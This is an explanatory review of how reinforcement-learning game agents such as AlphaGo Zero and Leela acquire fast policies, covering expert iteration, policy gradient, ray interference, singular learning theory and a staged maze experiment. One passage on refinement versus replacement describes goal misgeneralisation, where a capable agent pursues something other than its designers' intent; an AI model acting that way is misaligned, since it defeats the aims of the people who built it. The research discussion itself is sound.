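# How game and planning agents trained by reinforcement learning acquire fast policies that are hard to explain

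## What a fast policy is and how reinforcement learning produces one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it act, scoring the outcome and adjusting the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have used it to build programs for Go, chess, shogi and many video games and puzzles, and the best of these programs now beat every human player at the board games. Most of them contain a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes gradually. Given a chess position, a trained network can produce a strong move in a single pass through its layers. It doesn't output a reason for the move, and nobody can find one just by inspecting the weights. Researchers want to know how training produces such a network, whether it passes through recognisable phases, and how much of the trained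 network people can come to understand.

### Basic terms

The *agent* is the program that acts, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on, such as the board and the opponent. The agent observes the current state, takes an action and eventually receives a *reward*, a number that its designers chose as the measure of success. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. An agent that has made a hundred moves therefore receives a single number, with no indication of which moves earned it.

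A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to turn its observations into probabilities over actions. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) write it as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They define the *value function* as the average reward that follows from a state if the agent keeps to a given policy. The value therefore depends on who is playing, so a winning endgame has a lower value for a player who cannot turn it into a win. A network can only estimate this value, and many game programs use a single network to output both the policy and the value estimate.

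In *self-play*, the agent plays against itself, which gives it an unlimited supply of games against an opponent of about its own strength. AlphaGo Zero began with completely random play, according to DeepMind (2017), the company that built it.

A *fast policy* is a network that computes move probabilities with a small, fixed amount of computation, so a hard position gets exactly as much arithmetic as an easy one. The network may run through the same layers a few times, as a much-studied agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban does, as long as the number of passes is small and fixed. A fast policy does not use *search*, which here means a program outside the network that tries out future moves before choosing one. The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a network with search, and "Leela" can refer to the full engine or to the network alone. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in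 a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses the name for the network alone.

To study how a policy develops, researchers save copies of the network, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. To find out what information a checkpoint holds, they often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the position, such as whether a pawn is passed, from the network's internal numbers (its activations). A *linear probe* does this using only a weighted sum. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in an accessible form. But the network may not use that information to pick its move, as Cruz (2025) points out in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. To find out if it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the move changes.

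### Learning from a search: expert iteration

The search in AlphaGo Zero is a *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations by simulating one line of play at a time. Every move in the tree has three numbers: the probability P that the network's policy gave it, the number N of simulations that have passed through it, and the average value Q of the positions reached that way. A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the largest Q + U, where U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). The bonus favours moves that the network rates as probable, but it shrinks as a move's visits increase, so the search also tries less-visited moves. The simulation stops when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once, and the search includes the result in the averages of all the moves that led there.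 After a set number of simulations, the visit counts of the available moves serve as the search's recommendation. Earlier forms of MCTS, including the one from which Anthony and colleagues started, had no network and estimated a position's value by playing random moves to the end of the game.

Anthony and colleagues named the training loop that joins the two parts *expert iteration*. The network, or apprentice, plays games against itself. The search, or expert, finds better moves in positions from those games, and the network is trained to imitate them. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which makes the expert stronger too. Silver and colleagues developed the same idea independently, but in AlphaGo Zero the search plays the training games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) then extended a more generic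 version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi. Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's method.

An invented example shows what the network learns from the search. A position has three legal moves, and the search runs 800 simulations.

| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Visits by the search | 120 | 640 | 40 |
| Training target (visits ÷ 800) | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
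| Network minus target | +0.35 | −0.50 | +0.15 |

Training measures the mismatch by the *cross-entropy*, which is the sum over all moves of the target times the negative natural logarithm of the network's probability. The three terms are 0.104, 0.963 and 0.080, which add up to about 1.15. Because the target is spread over three moves, the lowest possible sum is 0.61, reached when the network's probabilities equal the target. The last row of the table gives the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the raw score from which the network computes each probability. Training adjusts the network against this slope, which raises B's score and lowers the other two.

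AlphaGo Zero's complete loss, the quantity that training reduces, puts this term beside two others:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here π is the target produced by the search, and p is the network's probabilities. The first term compares the network's value estimate v with the actual result z of the game, and the last penalizes large weights θ.

The target records which moves the search preferred, but not why. In the example, the bonus for move A was eventually about nine times as large as the bonus for move B (0.5/121 against 0.3/641), so the simulations kept going to B only because the positions behind it scored better on average. Perhaps A loses a knight four moves later. The search tree contains that line of play while the search is running, but the target contains only three numbers. Anthony and colleagues mention, as a convenience for distributed computing, that a vector of well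 under a kilobyte can summarise a plan from their 10,000-simulation search. The network may fit the 0.80 with any internal computation that produces it. It could work through the moves that lose the knight, or it could respond to some pattern that usually goes with losing a knight, and the training loss would be the same either way.

The compressed target works well. Anthony and colleagues tested it on Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board, using a nine-by-nine board. They trained one network on the single move that the search chose and another on the visit shares. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger (Elo is the rating scale of competitive chess). Anthony and colleagues attribute this to the visit shares penalising a confusion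 between two nearly equal moves less than a blunder. After further training, the fast policy won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. This search was weak, since it judged positions by random play. When the network guided the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games, and the network could then be trained to imitate this stronger search.

### Learning from reward alone: policy gradient

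The other route has no teacher. In a *policy-gradient* method, the agent samples a move from its own policy, then makes that move more probable if things went better than expected and less probable if they went worse. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) describe this as increasing the average of A(s,a) · log π(a|s), where the *advantage* A is the sampled move's outcome minus the value function's prediction. Such training is *model-free* if the agent neither receives nor explicitly builds a simulator of its environment.

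In the same three-move example, the agent plays B, which it does with probability 0.3, and its estimated chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The advantage is +0.10, and the raw scores of A, B and C shift in proportion to −0.05, +0.07 and −0.02. If the agent had played A, the update would have contained no evidence about B. One policy-gradient step gives a single noisy number about one move, whereas a search grades every move it visits.

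This makes exploration fragile. Once a move's probability reaches zero, the agent never samples it, so it never sees the move's reward and cannot restore its probability. Miłosz and colleagues call this failure "self-sealing". The usual remedy is an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping the probabilities spread out, but this also gives probability to moves that no competent player would consider. When Miłosz and colleagues ran self-play on a strong chess network without such a safeguard, the policy collapsed onto a single opening line.

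Anthony and colleagues compared the two routes on Hex. They started expert iteration and REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient algorithm, from the same network and averaged five training runs of each. Expert iteration reached stronger policies sooner, and its results varied little between runs. The comparison covers one game on a small board. Expert iteration also needs an environment in which a program can try out moves and take them back.

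Training a network to imitate a search causes problems if the network must later play without one. The search may give a move 80% of its visits because a player who can search again next turn will find the difficult follow-up, but a player without search may miss it. The training positions also come from stronger, search-assisted games, so they differ from those the network reaches on its own. Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct both problems by giving a Leela network about two thousand steps of policy-gradient self-play without search. Their best-rated version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points, and they warn that picking the best of many configurations inflates the figure. Either the mismatch weakens play only slightly, or the run was too short to correct much of it.

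### The comparison with intuition

Anthony and colleagues took their title and motivation from dual-process theory in psychology, which holds that people have two modes of thought. System 1, or intuition, is fast, automatic and unconscious, while System 2 is slow, conscious and rule-following. In expert iteration, the network corresponds to System 1 and the tree search to System 2. A student who analyses many chess positions starts to have better first ideas, which make the next analysis more productive. Similarly, expert iteration uses the search to improve the network, and the improved network then makes the next search more effective.

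The resemblance to human thinking goes little further. The Hex experiments compared algorithms and did not study people. A tree search is slow and explicit, but it isn't conscious, and it works with averages and visit counts that no player would give as a reason for a move. Someone who has deliberated over move A can often say afterwards what was wrong with it, whereas the apprentice network received only the 0.15. Anthony and colleagues also write that networks in standard reinforcement learning choose actions "with no lookahead". That was a natural assumption in 2017 about a program without a search, but it has to be tested for each network, and for some it now looks wrong.

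### Three senses of "unexplained"

People who call these policies unexplained may have any of three things in mind, and progress on one can leave the others untouched.

They may mean that the agent gives no reasons. It outputs a list of probabilities over legal moves, and neither training route requires anything more. A commentary from another program would not establish how the agent chose its move, since it could be plausible and still describe a different computation.

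People who call a fast policy hard to explain may mean that the network's internal features need not match human concepts. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured a Leela network's preferences using terms such as king safety from the chess engine Stockfish. They acknowledge as a limitation that the network probably encodes features that do not map cleanly onto such terms. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe the behaviour of modern engines as opaque even to experts. Yet when they broke a chess network's activations down into 8,192 features, many corresponded to familiar tactics such as forks and pins, and others made sense once they looked at which squares were involved. That network had learned to predict human moves, so human concepts were more likely to appear in it than in one trained on self-play.

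Or they may mean that nobody knows whether the network arrives at its move by rules of thumb or by *look-ahead*, which is computation inside the network that represents and uses moves later than the next one. Cruz frames the question as whether the network uses planning algorithms or pattern matching and heuristics. Strong play doesn't settle this, because a large enough stock of patterns might also produce it. Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead in a Leela network on tactical puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues then found puzzles in which the same network computes the winning line but still outputs a different move, which suggests that look-ahead and rules of thumb can compete within one network. Even an agent shown to look ahead would give no reasons for its moves, and a chess player might still not recognize its features.

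### Playing strength with and without search

Silver and colleagues tested how much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from its network and how much from its search. They rated Go programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to about a 75% chance of winning, in a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. The final AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185, while its network alone, always playing the most probable move, scored 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 using a search spread over 176 graphics processors, scored 3,144. With one pass through the network per move, AlphaGo Zero was thus nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, and search added another 2,130 points.

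Those figures are now out of date. For chess, Monroe and colleagues measured Leela-CF, a Leela network with 191 million parameters, in a tournament of searchless players. It reached 2374 ± 37 when it played its policy's top move, which takes one network evaluation. It reached 2466 ± 36 when it evaluated the position after every legal move and picked the best, which takes roughly twenty times the computation. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) describes the same two tests on puzzles and puts the usual advantage of the second method at about 150 points. The second method is a search one move deep, so strictly speaking only the 2374 figure belongs to a fast policy.

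Monroe and colleagues trained the network on a fixed set of games from an earlier reinforcement-learning run of Leela, not on games it played itself. In those games, a search using another network chose the moves. This amounts to the imitation half of expert iteration, done once, on a large scale. The paper reports no comparable rating with search, so a gap like AlphaGo Zero's cannot be computed. With search, engines using networks of this design won three online computer tournaments whose entrants included Stockfish, usually considered the strongest chess engine.

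A rating like this means little without its pool of opponents. Miłosz and colleagues note that one searchless chess agent rates 2895 against humans in online blitz and 2299 in a tournament of engines. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the word "grandmaster" to the network that Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned. They report that the network, using a single pass per move, won all five games against a human rated above 2100. Five games against one player well short of grandmaster strength do not justify that title. Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master" because nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments.

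Puzzle scores also can't replace games as a measure of strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the same network on puzzles alone, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 Elo points.

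## Mathematical accounts of why learning comes in steps

In many runs, reward stays nearly flat for a long stretch, called a *plateau*, and then rises quickly, even though both training routes change a network's weights a little at a time. According to the theory of *ray interference*, plateaus come from the way an agent gathers its own training data, while according to *singular learning theory*, they come from a trade-off between how well a policy performs and how complex it is. Both theories have exact results only for simplified learners, and neither has a proof that covers a full-sized game agent.

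### Ray interference

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, consider tasks whose reward is a sum of components that one network has to learn together, such as picking up pellets and avoiding ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. Their smallest example is a *contextual bandit*, a one-move game in which the agent sees context 1 or 2 and picks action 1 or 2. It earns a reward of 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. J₁ and J₂ are the agent's probabilities of choosing correctly in contexts 1 and 2, so total performance J = J₁ + J₂ is at most 2.

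The policy has three weights:

J₁ = σ(θ₁ + θ₃)  J₂ = σ(θ₂ − θ₃)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ each apply in one context, while both contexts share θ₃, a general bias towards action 1. Raising θ₃ improves play in context 1 and worsens it in context 2.

Policy gradient moves the weights in the direction that increases J fastest. That direction is the sum of two gradients, J₁(1 − J₁)·(1, 0, 1) for context 1 and J₂(1 − J₂)·(0, 1, −1) for context 2. The cosine of the angle between them is −½ whatever the weights are, so the two contexts always pull partly against each other. Schaul and colleagues call this *interference*. With u₁ short for J₁(1 − J₁) and u₂ for J₂(1 − J₂), performance changes at these rates:

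dJ₁/dt = 2u₁² − u₁u₂
dJ₂/dt = 2u₂² − u₁u₂

Time t is the number of updates multiplied by the step size, in the limit of very small steps. The first term in each line is the context's own progress, and the second is the damage from the other context's updates.

Both rates are zero only when u₁ and u₂ are both zero, which leaves four fixed points:

| J₁, J₂ | Type | Behaviour nearby |
|---|---|---|
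| 0, 0 | Unstable | Total performance grows away from it |
| 0, 1 | Saddle | Learning approaches along one direction and leaves along another |
| 1, 0 | Saddle | The same, with the contexts exchanged |
| 1, 1 | Attractor | Learning ends here, at the optimum |

Suppose the agent starts at J₁ = 0.05 and J₂ = 0.20. This gives u₁ = 0.0475 and u₂ = 0.16, so J₂ rises at a rate of 0.044 while J₁ falls at a rate of 0.003. The agent gets worse in context 1 although the rewards there have not changed. Schaul and colleagues call the region where this happens *winner-take-all*. Near (0, 0), it includes every start where one J is more than twice the other, which is 59% of starts if they are spread evenly over all directions. In this example, the agent nearly masters context 2 first, which brings it close to the saddle at (0, 1) with even less skill in context 1 than it began with.

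It then stays there for a long time. With context 2 fully learned, the equation for context 1 becomes dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)². J₁ then takes about 506 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.5, and about 5,009 units if it starts at 0.0001. Learning is slow because the agent rarely chooses the rewarded action. At J₁ = 0.001 it does so once in a thousand visits to context 1, and the other 999 visits earn no reward and therefore produce no update. An agent that performs badly thus collects little data from which to improve, which Schaul and colleagues call the *coupling* of performance and learning progress.

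Supervised learning removes the coupling, because a teacher supplies the correct action every time. The interference is unchanged, with the same cosine of −½, but the rate for context 1 becomes J₁(1 − J₁)(1 − 2J₁ + J₂). With context 2 fully learned, J₁ now takes about 4 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.5, and starting from 0.0001 adds only about one more. From the earlier starting point of 0.05 and 0.20, both contexts improve. Interference can still reduce performance in a context, but only in one that is already ahead. Schaul and colleagues also prove that the supervised objective, log J₁ + log J₂, never speeds up again after slowing down, so its learning curve cannot contain a plateau followed by a jump.

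Under policy gradient, the size of a component's update is proportional to u(1 − u), where u is its current performance. Under supervised learning, it is proportional to 1 − u. The two differ only by the factor u, which makes policy-gradient updates vanish at zero performance as well as at perfect performance. Schaul and colleagues show that any component with this property creates a saddle point and, under some smoothness assumptions, a plateau near it. Negative interference then pushes training towards that plateau.

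In their simulations, half of the runs that started at a total performance of 0.2 met a plateau flat enough to make learning about ten times slower than necessary. Removing either ingredient eliminated the severe plateaus, whether by giving each context its own network or by having a uniformly random player choose the training actions. Mixing in 10% random actions is enough to keep the update from vanishing at zero performance. With eight contexts and eight actions, the learner typically learned about three components before its first plateau and then the rest one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the last. Schaul and colleagues suggest that performance on the last components declines while the others are being learned, and that the last components can then be learned only through weight changes that leave the earlier ones intact.

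These results are about bandits, and Schaul and colleagues offer the Ms. Pac-Man case as a hypothesis. They note that many deep reinforcement-learning runs have no visible plateaus. Plateaus also don't prove ray interference, because Saxe and colleagues had earlier found stepwise learning in supervised networks with only linear layers, where poor performance does not limit the data the network receives.

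In a more recent test, reported in *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning on one easy and one hard mathematics problem. When the problems were unrelated, the model soon solved the easy one and stalled on the hard one. When they were closely related, it did better on the hard problem but still needed many more steps than when it trained on that problem alone. The coupling is especially clear in their algorithm because it scores each attempt against the average of its group. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the scores are equal and the update for that problem is zero. The model trained on the hard problem alone faced this obstacle too, so the extra delay in the mixed runs points to interference between the problems.

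AlphaZero-type training falls between the bandit's two cases. The network learns to imitate the search by supervised learning, so a good move with a tiny probability can still receive a large correction. But the search has to visit the move first, and it favours moves the network already rates as probable. There should therefore be some coupling, though less than in pure policy gradient. Schaul and colleagues did not analyse this case.

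### Singular learning theory for policies

Ray interference describes the path that training takes, while singular learning theory describes which policies the evidence favours after a given amount of experience. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended it to reinforcement learning.

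Their central quantity is the *regret* G(w) = R_max − R(w), where R(w) is the expected reward of the policy with weights w and R_max is the highest expected reward that any weights achieve. In the two-context bandit, the regret is 2 − J₁ − J₂.

The learner in the theory is Bayesian. Where ordinary training adjusts one set of weights, a Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and revises it as experience comes in. The experience consists of n *trajectories*, which are complete records of games or episodes. Each trajectory τ has its own regret g(τ), the best expected reward from its starting state minus the reward that the agent actually got. To judge weights w from games that other versions of the agent played, Elliott and colleagues use a weighted average:

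Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] · g(τᵢ)

The ratio is the probability that the candidate w would produce that trajectory, divided by the probability that wᵢ, the version that played the game, would produce it. The terms that depend on the environment cancel, so only the action probabilities matter. If the candidate gives the two moves of a short game probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the version that played it gave them 0.3 and 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the game counts double.

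The *generalised posterior*, the distribution after n trajectories, is then

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n Gₙ(w)),

where φ is the *prior*, the distribution before any data. Ordinary Bayesian statistics would use the probability of the data at this point. Rewards are not probabilities, so Elliott and colleagues borrow a principle from control theory that makes probability proportional to e to the power of minus the cost.

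#### The local learning coefficient

The theory measures complexity by the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), written λ. If weights w* lie at the bottom of a basin in the regret surface, the volume of nearby weights whose regret is at most ε higher shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks.

With a single weight w and regret G = w², the regret stays below ε while w is within √ε of zero, so λ = ½. For G = w⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ = ¼. A weight with no effect on regret adds nothing to λ. If regret grows like w² in each of d independent directions, λ = d/2. The LLC is therefore low when many changes to a policy's weights keep regret low, and it rises as more weights must be set precisely. This kind of complexity is not directly connected to how hard a policy is for a person to describe.

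#### The free-energy formula

How much of the posterior lies in the basin around w*? Weights whose excess regret is much larger than 1/n contribute almost nothing, because the exponential factor suppresses them. What remains is a region whose volume is about (1/n)^λ, multiplied by the factor e^(−nG) that the whole basin shares. The *free energy* F is minus the logarithm of this product:

F = nG + λ log n

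A basin with a lower free energy holds more of the posterior. Elliott and colleagues prove a precise version of the free energy formula, with the estimate Gₙ in place of G and an error that grows more slowly than log n. The regret term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term grows only logarithmically, so complexity matters most when there is little data.

Now compare a simple policy that has regret G₁ and complexity λ₁ with a better but more complex one that has G₂ and λ₂. With δG = G₁ − G₂ and δλ = λ₂ − λ₁, both positive, the difference in free energy is

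F₁ − F₂ = n δG − δλ log n.

While this is negative the simple policy holds more of the posterior, and once it turns positive the complex policy does. The switch comes at the *critical sample size* n*, where the difference is zero:

n* / log n* = δλ / δG

For example, suppose δλ is 98, about the difference between the average LLC estimates for two successive phases in Elliott and colleagues' maze experiment, and δG is assumed to be 0.05. The ratio δλ/δG is then 1,960, and n* is about 19,350 trajectories. The equation has another root just above 1, but the formula holds only for large n, so this root is meaningless.

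| Trajectories n | n δG | δλ log n | Favoured policy | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 677 | Simple | about 10²⁷² to 1 |
| 19,000 | 950 | 965.5 | Simple | about 5 million to 1 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 970.5 | Complex | about 6 trillion to 1 |

Because probability depends exponentially on free energy, a 5% increase in data reverses overwhelming odds. Elliott and colleagues call such a reversal a *Bayesian phase transition*. From it they predict that, in ordinary training, reward should plateau between sudden jumps and the local learning coefficient (LLC) should rise at each jump. An agent should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

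The formula can suggest the order of the phases, but it cannot yet predict when they will occur, so 19,350 should not be read as a forecast. The formula leaves out terms that do not grow with n, including the prior's contribution, and Elliott and colleagues note that a different prior could delay a transition or remove it. The result also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies δG by ten and lowers n* to about 1,420. The maze agent played 9,600 games in parallel for each update, so 19,350 games would be about two updates, but the first major change in its policy came after roughly a thousand updates. Matching that would require a δG below 0.0002 or a measure of n other than the number of games played.

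#### What the theorem requires

The proof requires that no reachable trajectory receive more reward than the best expected reward from its starting state. This holds in a deterministic environment, such as a maze where each step always has the same result, provided the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails if the best available bet gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance, because the expected reward is 1 but a lucky trajectory receives 2. Elliott and colleagues state this condition in the November 2026 revision of the paper, made after Edmund Lau found an error in the original. The theorem may not apply to self-play, because an opponent that chooses moves randomly may blunder and give the agent more than the best expected reward. The opponent also changes during training, while the theorem assumes a fixed environment.

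The luck condition is enough for optimal policies, but the theory is also meant to explain plateaus before the end of training, which involve suboptimal policies. For these, one must separately check that the regret estimates do not vary too much near the policy. The theory also requires the policy to be a smooth (strictly, analytic) function of its weights. The maze network does not meet this requirement because it uses the common ReLU unit, whose output has a sharp corner at zero.

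The largest gap is between the Bayesian learner and gradient descent. The two share an objective, since following the slope of Gₙ gives a policy-gradient update of the REINFORCE type. But the posterior covers all possible weights at once, while gradient descent moves a single set of weights by small local steps. Nobody has proved that gradient descent follows the posterior. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that, in supervised learning, every sudden change during training has a matching shift in the posterior. In one set-up of their small model, every transition they observed lowered the loss and raised the LLC, as the hypothesis requires. They too had to ignore constant terms to infer a critical sample size, and they were more confident in transitions at large n.

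### Refinement or replacement

The two theories also have different implications for early skills. Elliott and colleagues say researchers usually assume, without stating it, that later policies refine and add to earlier ones, and that an agent stops short of the optimum because it has had too little computation or a poor optimiser. They propose instead that a later policy can use a different algorithm. An agent in a maze might learn to head for the corner where the goal usually is, and later learn to head for the goal itself. The second rule is not a refinement of the first, and the two conflict whenever the goal is somewhere else.

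On this alternative view, an agent may stop short of a better policy because a simpler one is still favoured at the current amount of data. The simpler policy remains favoured as long as δλ is greater than (n / log n) δG. With δλ at 98 and a million trajectories, its expected reward can be at most 0.0014 below that of the better policy. More data lowers this limit but never brings it to zero, so a policy with a slightly wrong goal could persist if it were simple enough. Elliott and colleagues see this as a possible source of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a capable agent pursues something other than what its designers intended.

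The mathematics allows a later policy to replace an earlier one but does not imply that it does. The free-energy formula compares two basins by their regret and their LLC, and neither measures whether the later policy includes the earlier one. An agent that kept its first skill and added a second could have the same regret and LLC as an agent that started over. In the two-context bandit, training that passes a saddle clearly adds a skill, because the agent still knows context 2 after it has learned context 1. To tell whether a real network has refined its earlier policy or replaced it, researchers need to compare what successive checkpoints do or examine their internals.

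### Observations that would tell the theories apart

Plateaus and jumps fit both accounts, so the useful evidence lies where their expectations differ.

| | Ray interference | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where training slows | Near a saddle, with a faint slope leading out | Near a local minimum of regret with a low LLC |
| What the agent learns first | The component with a head start | The policy with the lower LLC |
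| Training on data from a random player | Plateaus shrink or vanish | Stages remain |
| A separate network for each component | Plateaus shrink or vanish | Stages can remain within a component |
| LLC at a jump | No prediction | Rises |

Changing the source of the data looks like the most decisive test. Schaul and colleagues recommend it as a check for ray interference, since fixed data removes the coupling between the policy and the data it learns from. Elliott and colleagues' theorem allows trajectories from almost any sequence of policies, and the leading terms of the free energy don't depend on which policies played the games. One could therefore train the same network on the same task using a random player's games. If the plateaus disappeared, coupling would have caused them, but if the same phases appeared in the same order, ray interference could not be the whole explanation. The task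 would need short episodes because the weight on each game is a product of one ratio per move. In long games, a few trajectories would dominate the average, adding noise that could itself stall learning.

The order of learning is another test. In the bandit, the two contexts are equally complex and random initialisation determines which one the agent learns first, so the order should vary between runs. If complexity determines the order, it should be the same in every run. A fixed order would not be enough to show that complexity is the cause, because an easy component may start ahead in every run. The experimenter would have to choose components with equal starting performance and different LLCs.

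Elliott and colleagues set out to test the prediction that the LLC rises at each jump. Such a rise supports their theory but doesn't count against the other one, because learning an additional component could well require more precisely set weights, whatever caused the delay before it. Their maze agent learned from its own games with a single shared network, so the coupling was present and interference was possible.

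## Controlled experiments with agents that learn in stages

Elliott and colleagues tested their prediction in an environment small enough to compute exactly how good any policy is. A mouse and a piece of cheese each occupy one square of an 11×11 room, which is surrounded by a wall that makes the full grid 13×13. The mouse can be on any of 121 squares and the cheese on any of the other 120, so there are 14,520 possible states. The agent moves the mouse up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall leaves the mouse where it was. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or time runs out.

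The reward for reaching the cheese on move T is γ^(T−1), where the *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1, so reaching it sooner earns a higher reward. With γ = 0.98, the reward is 0.83 on the tenth move and 0.68 on the twentieth. The cheese appears on a random square with probability α, the *mixing parameter*, and in the top-left corner otherwise.

The network has 15 convolutional layers, which are standard in image recognition, followed by a few ordinary layers that output the four move probabilities. Elliott and colleagues trained it with plain REINFORCE, without a value function. A run lasted 8,138 updates, or about five billion moves, and took roughly three hours on one graphics card. They trained 14 or 15 agents, each from a different random seed, for each combination of α (0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7) and γ (0.97, 0.98 or 0.99).

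### The phases of the maze agent

Most runs went through three kinds of behaviour, which Elliott and colleagues number 1, 2b and 3.

| Phase | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Up-or-left (1) | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is |
| Corner (2b) | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it lies on the way |
| Cheese (3) | Takes a shortest path to the cheese |

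The agents entered the up-or-left phase very early at every setting. This crude policy still earns reward because the walls guide the mouse into the corner, where the cheese often is, but half its moves do nothing once the mouse is against a wall. An agent in the corner phase no longer makes these useless moves. It also goes straight to the cheese if the cheese is directly above or directly to the left of the mouse. When the cheese is on a random square, this policy reaches it from 29% of starting states. At α = 0.6, an agent in the corner phase therefore finds the cheese in 57.5% of episodes, while an agent in the cheese phase always finds it.

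In terms of behaviour, the last transition partly refines the corner policy and partly replaces it. In the 29% of states where the corner policy already leads to the cheese, its moves remain optimal. When the cheese is below and to the right of the mouse, every move of the corner policy takes the mouse farther from the cheese, so the agent has to reverse its behaviour.

Some runs skipped the corner phase. At γ = 0.99 with α at 0.6 or 0.7, the agents always went directly from the up-or-left phase to the cheese phase, and at γ = 0.98 with α = 0.7 some of them did. One reason may be that the corner policy improves less on the up-or-left policy when γ is high. For a mouse on the top row, ten squares from a cheese in the corner, walking straight left earns 0.83 at γ = 0.98, while wasting half its moves on the wall earns 0.68 on average. At γ = 0.99, the figures are 0.91 and 0.83. By the free-energy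 formula, the corner policy then needs more data to overtake the up-or-left policy, and the cheese policy may overtake both first. However, a smaller gain also weakens the policy gradient, so a non-Bayesian explanation fits the skipped phases equally well.

For agents that did enter the corner phase, Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of updates before the transition with the formula −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ), which was off by at most 9.1%. It gives about 990 updates at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, and about 740 at the same α and γ = 0.97. The delay grows with α in this formula, but their informal argument implies that it should shrink, because putting the cheese on a random square more often should strengthen the incentive to leave the up-or-left phase.

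### Detecting a phase automatically

Elliott and colleagues date the transitions by comparing policies directly. A policy assigns four probabilities to each of the 14,520 states, so it is a point in a 58,080-dimensional space. Each phase corresponds to a region of that space. The region for the corner phase contains the policies that never move right or down, never push against a wall on the way to the corner, and go straight to a cheese directly above or directly to the left of the agent. Elsewhere, any mix of up and left is allowed. The detector measures the straight-line (L²) distance from the current policy to the nearest policy in the region. The policy counts as being in the phase if this distance is less than 15% of the maximum possible.

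The threshold matters because the phases are similar. By these definitions, the up-or-left policy breaks the rules of the corner phase in only about a quarter of states. With a threshold above 16%, the detector reported the corner phase too early, and below 5% it found no phases in any run. Between 8% and 16%, the measured length of the corner phase stayed within 25% of its usual value, but the gap between entering the up-or-left phase and entering the corner phase grew by up to 43%. The measured start of a phase therefore depends partly on the chosen threshold.

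The detector also finds only phases that researchers have already described. When Elliott and colleagues looked through individual runs, they saw an occasional extra phase, in which the agent plays optimally only when the mouse is on one side of the cheese, and they had to define another region for it. The detector would show an unnoticed behaviour as a gap between phases or assign it to the nearest phase.

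### Complexity in each phase

Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC of a checkpoint by taking 6,000 small noisy steps from its weights, with a pull towards lower regret and a pull back to the starting point. They repeated this five times, averaged how far the regret rose above its starting value, and multiplied by 1,000. They did this for 25 runs at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, with six checkpoints in each phase.

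| Phase | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation | Average rise in regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-or-left | 28.4 | 5.7 | 0.028 |
| Corner | 126.2 | 47.0 | 0.126 |
| Cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 | 0.329 |

The estimate rose quickly at each transition while the regret fell, as the theory predicts. The last column is the estimate divided by 1,000. In the cheese phase, it shows that the noisy steps reduced the agent's reward by about a third of the largest possible reward. That is a large disturbance, because the theory defines the estimated quantity in an ever smaller neighbourhood of the weights. The ranking of the phases is therefore more trustworthy than the values. Elliott and colleagues also expect the estimates to have a bias that depends on the step size.

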